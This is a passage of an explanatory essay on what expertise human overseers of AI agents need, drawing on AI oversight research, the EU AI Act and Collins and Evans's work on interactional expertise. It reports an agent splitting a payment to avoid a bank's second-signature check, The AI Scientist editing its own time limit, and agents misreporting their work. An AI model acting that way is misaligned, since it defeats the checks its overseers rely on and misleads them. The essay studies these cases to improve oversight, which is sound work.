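# What Kind of Expertise a Human Overseer of an AI Agent Needs

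## What an overseer of an AI agent does, and what the job presupposes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system at work and step in when something goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines it as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it, typically while it runs, to reduce the risks sufficiently. Many of its difficulties are familiar from older kinds of automation, but AI agents add some new ones.

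An AI agent turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with tools such as files, programs and websites, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions and leaves any action to the user. The agent's large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes the steps, and other software runs the commands, opens the pages and edits the files. OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT in July 2025, and programmers and scientists now hand work to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

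An overseer is a person whose job is to notice and stop an agent's harmful or wrong actions. Often the overseer also uses the agent, like a programmer who approves each command before it runs. But the user and the overseer can be different people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental-health chatbot while an overseer watches the conversation for signs of danger.

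### From goal to plan to execution

Suppose a small firm gives an agent the goal of paying every supplier invoice that falls due this month. The agent makes a plan to collect the invoices from the firm's mailbox, match each one to an order, enter the payments at the bank, send them, and report back. It then executes the plan by opening the mailbox, logging in to the bank, and making the transfers.

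*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a person asks for and what the agent does. The firm in the example has delegated the judgement of how to do the job as well as the work itself, and the agent may revise its plan halfway, when a login fails or an invoice turns up without an order number. Things can go wrong when the model misreads the goal, or later, when the agent carries out a sensible plan on real files and software.

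A person can step in at four points. Before the agent starts, the firm can limit which folders the agent may read and how much it may spend, decide which actions need confirmation, and supply context, such as the fact that one supplier always bills twice. Once there is a plan, someone can read it and approve, change or refuse it. During the run, someone can follow the record of the agent's actions and halt the run. Afterwards, someone can review the payments and the record. Passi and Singh call the work done before execution, including revising plans, "steering". They call oversight during the run "real-time monitoring" and the review afterwards "post-hoc auditing".

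Each of these methods has drawbacks. If the firm gives few instructions, the agent has to guess the rest, but if it spells out every detail, it saves little work over paying the invoices itself. A plan is short and can be reviewed before the agent does anything, but the approval covers only that plan, and the agent may depart from it. Watching the run is difficult because the agent acts faster than people read.

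Reviewing an agent's work afterwards removes the time pressure, but the overseer still has a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking how they reached the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log. With the firm's invoices, the problem is worse because the firm has already paid by the time anyone reviews them.

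### Wrong plans and unsafe plans

Most bad plans miss their goal or reach it clumsily, with consequences that the people concerned can bear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude found out which drinks the staff wanted and stocked them, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A sensible overseer would have stopped the sales below cost, but nobody came to serious harm.

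An unsafe plan is one that would cause serious harm if carried out, even if it would achieve the stated goal. That last clause matters most for oversight. In the invoice example, a plan to pay every invoice on the first of the month, weeks before some are due, is wrong but not unsafe, because the firm loses only a little interest. Suppose instead that one invoice, for €24,000, comes with a message saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent plans to update the supplier's record from the message and pay. Because the bank requires a second signature on any transfer above €10,000, the agent plans to split the payment into three transfers of €8,000. At the end, every invoice shows as paid, and the agent has done what the firm asked. But if a fraudster wrote the message, the firm has lost €24,000, and the agent has avoided the one check that might have prevented the loss.

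Agents have taken such routes in practice, though little was at stake in the best-documented early case. In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, an agent for running research from idea to written paper. Its developers had put a time limit on each experiment. Passi and Singh report that when experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiment run faster. This is still worrying, because other limits protect more than a computing budget, and somebody who saw only the finished experiment would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had tampered with a limit.

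An overseer who asks only whether a plan will work can approve an unsafe one, because unsafe plans can work too. Whether a wrong action is also unsafe depends partly on what the agent can access. An agent that is easily swayed by persuasive customers might lose some metal cubes if it runs a vending machine, but it is dangerous if it holds a firm's bank login.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

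Passi and Singh argue that assigning a person to oversee an agent achieves little unless four conditions hold. *Knowledge* is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where its limits are, how it tends to fail, and what its controls are for. *Observation* means the person can see and interpret what the agent is doing, including the intermediate steps and the assumptions behind them. *Control* is the power to direct the work, for example by restricting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions. *Intervention* is stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or to undo its actions.

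They say that builders of agents offer plenty of intervention and some control but too little knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation box is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. When OpenAI announced its agent mode, it assured users that they were "always in control" and could interrupt at any point.

An overseer who can interrupt an agent but cannot tell which plans are unsafe does no better than someone stopping plans at random. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 plans are unsafe, and this overseer halts a tenth of all plans on a vague feeling. On average, they stop 2 unsafe plans and 98 sound ones, and let 18 unsafe plans through. Halting half of all plans would catch 10 unsafe ones and block 490 sound ones. However often the overseer intervenes, on average 2 per cent of the plans they stop are unsafe, the same proportion as among the plans they let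 pass. They can be sure of catching every unsafe plan only by stopping every plan, which leaves no reason to have the agent.

The overseer also needs knowledge to decide what to do after pressing the button. Halting the invoice agent between the second and third transfer leaves a supplier's bill part-paid and the records inconsistent with the bank's. Gardhouse and colleagues note that rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, and that some actions leave none. They make a similar point about emergency switches that trip on a set signal, because somebody has to foresee the signal, which is hard when the agent is working in a situation that nobody planned for.

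A person who understands little can still usefully stop an agent when an alarm sounds or a colleague shouts, but that person is relying on the knowledge of the colleague or of whoever designed the alarm. Without such help, the person is in what Passi and Singh, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, call a "moral crumple zone", likely to be blamed for a failure they could do little to prevent. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than a less reliable one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. People who rely on automation for a long time may also lose the skills they would need when it fails.

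Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose work was the subject of a talk at the 2025 seminar, offer a rival list of conditions. As Ditz and colleagues summarise it, an overseer needs epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the consequences of intervening), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers roughly what Passi and Singh split into knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and intervention. Passi and Singh have no counterpart to the other two, which are included because an overseer who is exhausted, under threat or indifferent can fail however much they know. These are fair additions, but knowledge is still necessary, since a rested and well-meaning person who cannot recognise an unsafe plan will approve it.

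Neither list specifies what the overseer's knowledge should be about. Passi and Singh define it as knowledge of the AI system, but the scientists in the fruit-fly laboratory where they did their fieldwork noticed the failures they describe because they knew biology. Elsewhere, Passi and Singh write that anticipating failure requires understanding the task, how the agent works and the field's standards of practice, and they advise organisations to identify which forms of domain expertise they need.

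### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but they are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays a small firm's invoices would probably fall outside the oversight rules.

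Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be in a position to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

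Article 26 sets the competence requirement for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 mentions competence, training and authority only for remote biometric identification systems. Two people who have all three must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Deployers can assign oversight to employees who use the system or to outsiders, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on. The Act does not oblige people who use AI privately to oversee it.

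Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed sensitive use and from 2 August 2028 to those tied to regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

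### Which competence?

Article 26 uses the word "necessary", but the Act does not say necessary for what, or how much is enough. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources. The 2026 amendments also loosened a related duty. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. This vagueness can be defended, because one law has to cover medical devices, exam marking and border control, and no single list of qualifications would suit them all. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on how both articles apply, and those could be more definite. Still, the lack of a definition matters a good deal because, as Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, assigning competent people is the only explicit oversight duty deployers have.

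Commentators interpret the competence required by Article 26 differently. Gardhouse and colleagues take it to mean the technical knowledge needed to understand how the AI system functions, though Article 26 doesn't say this. Ditz and colleagues allow for two kinds of overseer: a doctor or judge who can evaluate a particular output, or someone trained to detect AI failures who has no expertise in the task. Article 14 lends some support to both readings because it mentions both the system's limitations and the correct interpretation of its output, and interpreting a diagnosis correctly requires some medical knowledge. Its stated purpose, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, suggests that an overseer should also know something about harm.

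The overseer might be missing any of three kinds of knowledge, and might need one of them or some mix. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field the agent is working in, such as biology, accounting or programming. An overseer who had it would find it odd for a firm to pay one €24,000 bill in three equal parts. Risk knowledge is knowledge of how that kind of work causes harm, through accident, attack or irreversible steps, together with the habit of looking for it. An overseer who had it would phone the supplier about the new bank account before any money moved. Agent knowledge is knowledge of how AI agents in particular go wrong and misreport what they did, and researchers have begun to interview developers who supervise agents about this. An overseer who had it would check the bank's own records instead of the agent's closing report.

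## Contributory and interactional expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, and people gain it by practising. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do the work, and people gain it by talking with practitioners over a long period. For example, a steelworker has contributory expertise, while an interpreter who has spent thirty years translating between Japanese and Brazilian steelmakers may have interactional expertise.

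Practitioners usually have both contributory and interactional expertise, because they learn a field's language while doing its work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, therefore call someone who has only the language a "special interactional expert", but the shorter "interactional expert" remains the usual term.

### The sociologist among the physicists

Collins began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, according to Times Higher Education's *The imitation game*. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time so faint that a detector must register movements far smaller than an atom. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) describes ten especially intense years from the mid-1990s, when he went to most of the field's conferences and emailed its members continually. By the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them, although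 he had never built apparatus, done the calculations or helped write a physics paper.

Philosophers often divide knowledge into facts and rules that people can write down and bodily skills. Collins's fluency in talking about physics was hard to place in either category, because he had not learned it from a set of rules and had none of the physicists' practical skills. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places this ability between the two.

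Collins and Evans reprint part of an argument from 2000 that gives an idea of how far Collins's interactional expertise went. He was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Physicists had already tested a prototype with 40-metre arms. Collins, taking up the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, suggested that the project did not yet understand its sources of noise well enough to build at full size. Barish answered that the prototype was already about as quiet as LIGO needed to be, and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the remaining factor of a hundred in sensitivity, so no unknown noise could spoil the result.

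Collins questioned this by asking whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the instrument. It had not, and Barish agreed that the longer detector would need more light. LIGO would therefore have to run in a configuration that nobody had fully explored on the prototype. Barish said that "of course" this configuration could bring noise of its own, but he called such noise technical, a matter of tedious hard work, and not fundamental.

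Collins had found a gap in an argument that looked complete, and he could not have learned where to look from a list of facts about gravitational waves. However, a physicist had raised the original doubts. Collins did not change Barish's mind, and he accepted that the decision belonged to the scientists, who had to answer for it.

### From the beer mat upwards

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans rank specialist knowledge in five levels, which Reagle summarizes in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, a fact short enough to print on a beer mat, such as "gravitational waves are ripples in space and time". A person can repeat it in a quiz but cannot do much else with it. Reagle gives the example of chess, where knowing how the bishop moves does not make someone a chess player. The second level is popular understanding, which a good popular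 book can give. It goes deeper, but people can rely on it only where the science is settled. The third is primary source knowledge, which comes from reading a field's journals. The fourth is interactional expertise, and the fifth is contributory expertise.

Anyone with a general education, a library and some perseverance can reach the third rung. To go higher, a person needs the specialists' tacit knowledge. In an interview quoted by the blog Anecdote, Collins explains this as know-how that people cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle.

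Scientists can need tacit knowledge to repeat each other's experiments. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how long a crystal rings after being struck), and Western laboratories took some twenty years to match the result. Collins attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Cardiff University's *Publications* lists what he thought scientists learn by visiting another laboratory but not by reading its papers. The hosts may have tricks that they keep quiet about or that journals have no room for. They may leave out a detail because they don't realize a visitor needs it, and the visitor doesn't know to ask. Some things have to be pointed at or felt. Visitors also pick up habits whose importance neither side has noticed, and abilities that nobody can explain, much as people form sentences in their own language without knowing how.

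Specialists also have tacit knowledge about whom to believe. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed early sightings of gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. Other physicists in the field ignored it. Collins and Evans use the case to mark the lower limit of interactional expertise, because the paper read like any other, and only someone who had spent time with the specialists would know that they did not take it seriously.

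Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and decided to keep it out of the public programme for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The papers were real, but they came from a few mavericks whom the scientific mainstream had rejected. Martin Weinel, a colleague of Collins and Evans, classes Mbeki's expertise as primary source knowledge and says the decision had tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

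Collins argues that a group needs practice to create its language, but an individual member may be able to learn it without practising. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played, but someone who has never held a racket can learn it from players. He adds that the physicists are in a similar position, since each practises only one or two narrow specialties, such as designing the suspension of a mirror, and relies on conversation to understand the other specialties. An outsider therefore lacks only the one or two practices that a newcomer to the field would learn.

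Collins may understate that difference. A physicist listening to a colleague from another specialty can draw on their own experience of failed measurements and malfunctioning equipment, which the outsider lacks. Experiments could help settle whether that experience matters.

### The imitation experiments

Collins and Evans adapted a parlour game to test whether an interactional expert can pass for a practitioner. In the original game, a hidden man pretends to be a woman and a hidden woman answers as herself, while a judge questions both and tries to tell them apart. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins explaining that he and Evans wanted a test of conversation because technical decisions often come out of committee debates.

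In the physics test, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions, through a go-between, to Collins and a second physicist. Rivelles (2006) reproduces one of them, about the sensitivity of a spherical detector. The rules excluded mathematics, nobody asked personal questions, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Nine other physicists then compared the two sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Collins reports that seven could not tell which was which and that the other two took him for the physicist.

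*An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006) overstates the result. It reports that seven of the nine judges picked Collins's answers as the real expert's, which would mean that he sounded more like a physicist than the physicist did. In fact, seven were undecided and two chose Collins. Two judges guessing at random would both have chosen him one time in four, so their votes add little evidence. All nine also read the same pair of scripts, so the test covered only one performance by one unusually well-prepared person. It is still striking that no judge identified the physicist, but the test could not show how Collins would have coped with the mathematics or with a problem at the laboratory bench.

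The experiments on colour-blindness and perfect pitch compared people who had heard very different amounts of talk about the ability they lacked. Colour-blind people have heard others discuss red and green all their lives. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for reference, is rare, and most people have had little contact with anyone who has it. If fluency comes from immersion in talk, colour-blind people should be able to pass as people who see colours, but people without perfect pitch should fail to pass as having it. Both predictions held, according to Cardiff University's summary of the 2006 paper. The failures over perfect pitch matter as much as the successes over colour because they show that judges can detect pretenders who haven't had practice in talking about the ability.

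Collins and Evans had proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that, in principle, someone who has only the language of a field can become as fluent as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe it, and they went on to test blind people, this time hoping and expecting to find a limit. In the games, blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted people pretended to be blind. Collins gives the success rates as 86 per cent for the blind and 13 per cent for the sighted.

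In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) quote one of the exchanges. A sighted judge asked how precisely people can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line. The blind participant replied that players are often badly placed to judge, because they are not usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre away. The answer is convincing, but a person could work out much of it from the layout of a court and the size of a millimetre. The participants had also lost their sight in early childhood, so the judges had to keep to questions about adult life.

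A separate American team has since varied the design. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out that judges in the earlier study of blindness made up their own questions, so some pretenders may have faced harder ones than others. Some people in that study also played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. Arsal's team asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. New judges, some blind and some sighted, read the descriptions one at a time and marked each as genuine or pretended. The sighted judges included specialists who train blind people to get around. The team concludes that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by immersion in the group, which supports the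 main idea but falls well short of the strong hypothesis.

A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objected to the experiments on colour and pitch because seeing colours is a normal capacity, hardly an expertise. Collins sees no reason why an expertise has to be rare. Fluent English is the same ability in France, where it counts as a valuable skill, as in England, where it goes unnoticed. This is a fair defence of the word "expertise", but it doesn't quite settle how much experiments on the colour-blind, who have had a lifetime of immersion in everyday talk, can show about an outsider who spends two years among engineers.

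### The body and the language

Some philosophers think that language without bodily experience does not amount to expertise. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) argue that Collins misunderstands embodiment, or how having a body shapes what people can think and know. In a published exchange three years later, Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took part in the same exchange, held that individuals become experts through practice with their bodies, whereas Collins held that they do so by joining a group.

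Much of the dispute concerned Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins took her as evidence that people can learn about practices they are physically unable to perform. Dreyfus and Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a sense of front and back, and that this was enough to ground her words in experience.

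Collins and Evans have made some concessions. In 2016 they accepted, for the sake of argument, that Madeleine had much more than a minimal body, since other people fed, washed and carried her and she could feel loved or hungry. But they asked how, if not through conversation, she came to understand the parts of other people's lives that she could not experience. They have also accepted that some conditions present from birth may affect brain development in ways that no amount of later conversation could make up for. Collins therefore suggests limiting the claim to people who have been unable to take part in a practice since early in life, but not since birth.

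On everything else their position has hardened. In *Virtual diversity*, published in *Social Studies of Science*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) say that in principle any human being can become fluent in the language of any human practice, given enough time and good will on both sides. They give the example of a doctor who treats a rare illness. The doctor has almost certainly never had it, but learns what it is like by talking to patients and other doctors. In their view, biology limits what people can do but not what they can understand. The example is persuasive evidence that doctors learn a lot this way, but it does not show that they end up understanding the illness as well as their patients do, which the strong hypothesis would require.

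### What practice teaches

Rodrigo Ribeiro and F. P. A. Lima raised a more practical objection in *The Value of Practice* (2016). Ribeiro had studied interpreters in the Brazilian steel industry and the training of novice mine workers, and had noticed that much of their learning took place close to the machinery. He distinguished three ways of entering a field: hearing the talk, hearing the talk and also seeing the work, and doing the work. Ribeiro and Lima argue that how a person enters a field determines how much they come to understand. They add that nobody has produced an example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone; even Collins had toured the detectors.

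Collins and Evans reply that their critics have confused what is efficient with what is necessary. Trainees find it helpful to see their future workplace, but that does not show whether longer and more intensive conversation could have taught them the same things. They think the experiments with blind people come closest to providing the missing example, since a blind person cannot have watched a tennis match.

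They also doubt that a visit teaches much. Someone who tours a gravitational-wave detector sees long concrete covers, steel tubes and unintelligible displays, and learns almost nothing about how the detector works. Collins remembered one occasion when being close to the equipment seemed to matter. At a smaller detector in Tokyo, his host told him that the instrument's unexplained noise could not come from light scattering inside the beam tube, because people could shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the opposite. Sanders changed his mind without having shaken the tube himself. Collins cannot remember whether he ever shook it, and he thinks it makes no difference.

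The story shows that an expert can learn a physical fact from a description, but somebody had to shake the tube first, and Sanders saw at once what the test meant because he already knew so much about detectors. It also doesn't refute Ribeiro and Lima's point about beginners. Even if talk alone could teach everything in principle, a trainee with only a year or two will learn faster near the work. Collins and Evans do not dispute this, and write that a sociologist who had the chance to join in the work would be a fool to refuse.

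The strong hypothesis may never get a clean test, because the conditions for one are rare. Collins and Evans concede that a failure would count against it only if the person had had every opportunity to learn the language, and that a success would support it only if the person had learned from language alone.

### How wide the concept should be

Other critics accept that interactional expertise exists but want to change the definition. Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, calls the distinction fruitful but finds inconsistencies and needless vagueness in how Collins and Evans describe it. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) partly concede this in *Expertise revisited II*, saying that the boundary between the two kinds of expertise has caused trouble from the start because some work consists of language. A literary critic's practice is writing and talking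 about books, so it is unclear what someone who could do only that would lack. Scientists who review papers for a journal are also hard to classify, because they contribute to a field mainly by discussing kinds of work they may never have done.

Collins and colleagues regard this as a philosophical irritation with few practical consequences, but they may underestimate those consequences. Lawyers, editors and policy advisers also work largely in words, so the test of whether someone can do the work or only talk about it doesn't give as clear an answer for them as it does for surgeons or steelmakers.

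Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) object that the concept of interactional expertise excludes too many people. They want to return to Collins and Evans's original 2002 definition, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with practitioners and carry out a sociological analysis of their work. They argue that a looser definition would help scientists recognise useful knowledge among patients, local residents and others without formal qualifications.

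Collins and Evans call their 2002 definition "interactional expertise lite". They wrote it to persuade fellow sociologists to take expertise seriously, and never meant it to qualify people to contribute to technical debates. Their main counterexample is the British controversy over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Some parents had watched their children develop signs of autism soon after the injection, and held strong and well-publicised views about the cause. These parents had a lot at stake and could talk about the subject interestingly, but they had not spent time among vaccine researchers and could not tell a credible paper from a cranky one. Collins and Evans think a definition fails if it counts these parents as experts on vaccine safety. They would ask how long a person has spent talking with the specialists, and whether that person knows without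 formal explanation which publications the specialists take seriously.

Collins and Evans think people without qualifications can have something to offer. After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists paid too little attention to what local farmers knew about how sheep graze. The farmers had contributory expertise in sheep farming. In Collins and Evans's view, the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to take in what the farmers could tell them.

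Based on that diagnosis, Collins and colleagues propose in the 2024 paper that scientists take responsibility for learning the language of experienced outsiders. They call the result "virtual diversity". The outsiders would not have to become fluent in science. This proposal is partly in line with Plaisance and Kennedy's position, but it leaves scientists to decide whose experience is worth learning about.

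It also depends heavily on the scientists. They must have a rich language for the relevant part of their work and be willing to let the newcomer join their social life, and the newcomer must be able to stay a long time. Collins and colleagues warn that people will be tempted to take a short cut, and that an investigator may feel entitled to speak for the whole group after some superficial conversation.

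## Whether one can judge work one cannot do

An overseer has to judge an agent's plan, a different task from carrying it out. Collins and Evans use the term meta-expertise for the ability to judge other people's expertise or work. Some meta-expertise requires no knowledge of the subject. For example, people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in northern England distrusted official reassurances because the same institution had not been fully open with them before. Collins and colleagues describe this as turning a social judgement about whom to trust into a technical judgement about what is true. Technical connoisseurship, downward discrimination and referred expertise draw more on knowledge of the work itself or of similar work.

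### Forms of meta-expertise

Technical connoisseurship is the trained ability to judge the results of a skill. An architect who has never laid a tile can say whether a tiler has done a bathroom properly, and so can many householders. Reagle quotes *Rethinking Expertise*, which defines it as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". The example also suggests that a connoisseur can miss serious faults. Crooked lines are visible, but nobody can tell by looking whether the tiler waterproofed the wall behind the tiles, and a leak there does far more damage than a crooked line.

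Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise that somebody else knows less than you do. It can take very little knowledge. A protester once argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them, and anyone with some basic science could tell this was wrong. But the ability doesn't help you judge people who know more than you do. Someone who can dismiss the protester's claim can't necessarily tell which of two plant geneticists is right.

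Referred expertise is expertise from one field applied in another. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, examine it by interviewing two directors of large scientific projects. Sanders is the LIGO manager who changed his mind about the shaken tube. Such directors must make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists who do that research must accept and respect those decisions. Collins and Sanders conclude that the directors manage this by combining interactional expertise in the new field with referred expertise from their old one.

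Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into two kinds. A high-energy physicist who moves to gravitational waves brings technical knowledge, but can apply it only after learning the new field's language. The physicist also brings experience with scientists, which is useful even without an understanding of the new field. For example, experienced managers know that people who champion an approach tend to insist that it is simple and ready to use and that rival approaches will never work, and they know when to discount this.

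Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the 2007 book, argues that Collins and Evans undervalue referred expertise when they write that scientists have little authority outside their own narrow fields. The reviewer thinks studying one part of science in detail teaches general lessons about the rest. If so, the directors are an encouraging precedent for overseers, since they make responsible decisions about work they have never done. But they had all practised some science, so their success doesn't show that someone who had practised none could do the same.

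### The argument that only practitioners can oversee

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that only people who can do a job should oversee an agent that does it. The argument has three premises:

1. To see that a plan is unsafe, a person must foresee what it would do.
2. Foreseeing this takes knowledge of the practice.
3. People gain that knowledge only by practising.

If all three are true, only a trained bookkeeper can safely oversee the invoice agent, even if the owner has spent years talking to bookkeepers.

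The first premise is too strong, because some faults are visible without any foresight. The firm could forbid splitting a payment to stay under the bank's €10,000 limit. A temporary worker who had never heard of invoice fraud could then check the plan against the rule and stop it. But the rule covers only what its author foresaw. If the agent planned to ask the bank for a higher limit instead, the rule would give the worker no grounds to stop it.

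The second premise is harder to assess because checking work can be much easier than producing it. It takes some trial and error to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, an owner who can't keep books can compare the total on the agent's report with the total on the bank statement. In both cases, a person can apply a simple test without knowing how anyone reached the result.

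Overseers seldom have a test like that for safety. An overseer can confirm that a plan reaches its goal by following one chain of steps to its end. Confirming that the plan does no serious harm on the way means thinking about everything else those steps might affect, and it is hard to know when to stop looking. Rejecting a plan is easier, because the overseer only has to find one harmful consequence.

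Some of those consequences are not written down anywhere. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, recall the early days of the TEA laser, a pulsed gas laser that many laboratories tried to copy. Scientists working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People in contact with a successful group would copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could do this without understanding why it mattered.

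An overseer who compared the first design with the diagram would have approved it. The second premise therefore looks right for young fields, where people have not yet written down what goes wrong, but it is weaker for mature ones. Once scientists had explained the trouble with the laser in terms of electrical inductance, a newcomer could have checked the length of the lead with a ruler.

### Whether practice is the only teacher

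Collins and Evans deny the third premise. They hold that an understanding gained through talk alone can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Collins and colleagues' 2024 paper on virtual diversity gives the example of sports coaches, and also of technical managers, who contribute to a field without being able to carry out its procedures.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because many coaches once played and the science managers had practised another science. The imitation experiments don't answer the question either, because they tested whether people could talk like practitioners, not whether they could find a dangerous step in a plan.

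Collins and Thorne also write that, even after his decades among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole when judging which papers deserve attention. The third premise still fails, because the missing training is in general physics rather than in detecting gravitational waves. But the gap does suggest a weaker premise, that a person who judges work in a field should have practised something reasonably close to it.

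Collins and Evans suggest that a person who knows only the language of a field will lose it, or begin to distort it, without regular contact with people who do the work. They say this idea still needs testing. If it is right, an owner who learned about bookkeeping from a bookkeeper, and then replaced the bookkeeper with an agent, would gradually become a worse overseer.

The argument for practitioners also has a problem when a task spans several specialties. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans's scheme works best when one specialty clearly covers the problem, and less well when several compete. An agent's plan can easily cross several. Paying the invoices involves bookkeeping, banking and fraud detection, and few people have practised all three. If only practitioners could oversee agents, no single person would be qualified to oversee many of their plans.

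### An agent that talks like an expert

People usually check whether somebody understands a subject by asking questions. This works fairly well between humans because becoming fluent in a field takes years, and few people do it without learning a good deal about the field. An AI agent can discuss bookkeeping, virology and contract law equally fluently. An overseer who asks it to explain its plan will get a confident explanation in the right vocabulary whether or not the plan is sound.

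Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, observes that language models produce fabrications as fluently as facts. A follow-up, *More problems of large language models*, sorts their failures into 13 kinds, three of which are failures of reflexivity. Collins and Thorne describe reflexivity as considering how much one knows about a subject before making a claim about it, which people do and language models do not.

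In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up versions of ChatGPT that answered from fringe physics papers. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team saw no reason why non-specialists would doubt them, but did not test this. Two physicists gave most of these answers zero or close to it out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT mostly scored between seven and nine on the same questions.

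The same paper describes a test that Collins gave a panel of language models. He told them that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected a system with such a massive black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low. Newer models may well do better. Still, Collins is not a physicist, and he knew which flaws to plant. This is some of the best evidence that an interactional expert can find faults in technical work. It came from giving the models a task with a known flaw rather than asking them how much they knew.

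### Collins on what language models know

Collins argued that computers cannot be socialised, meaning that they do not grow into the life of a group. Without this objection, his theory might seem to imply that language models have interactional expertise, since he thinks language is enough for understanding and the models have plenty of it. He had already accepted in the 1990s that a machine would not need a human body to learn a language.

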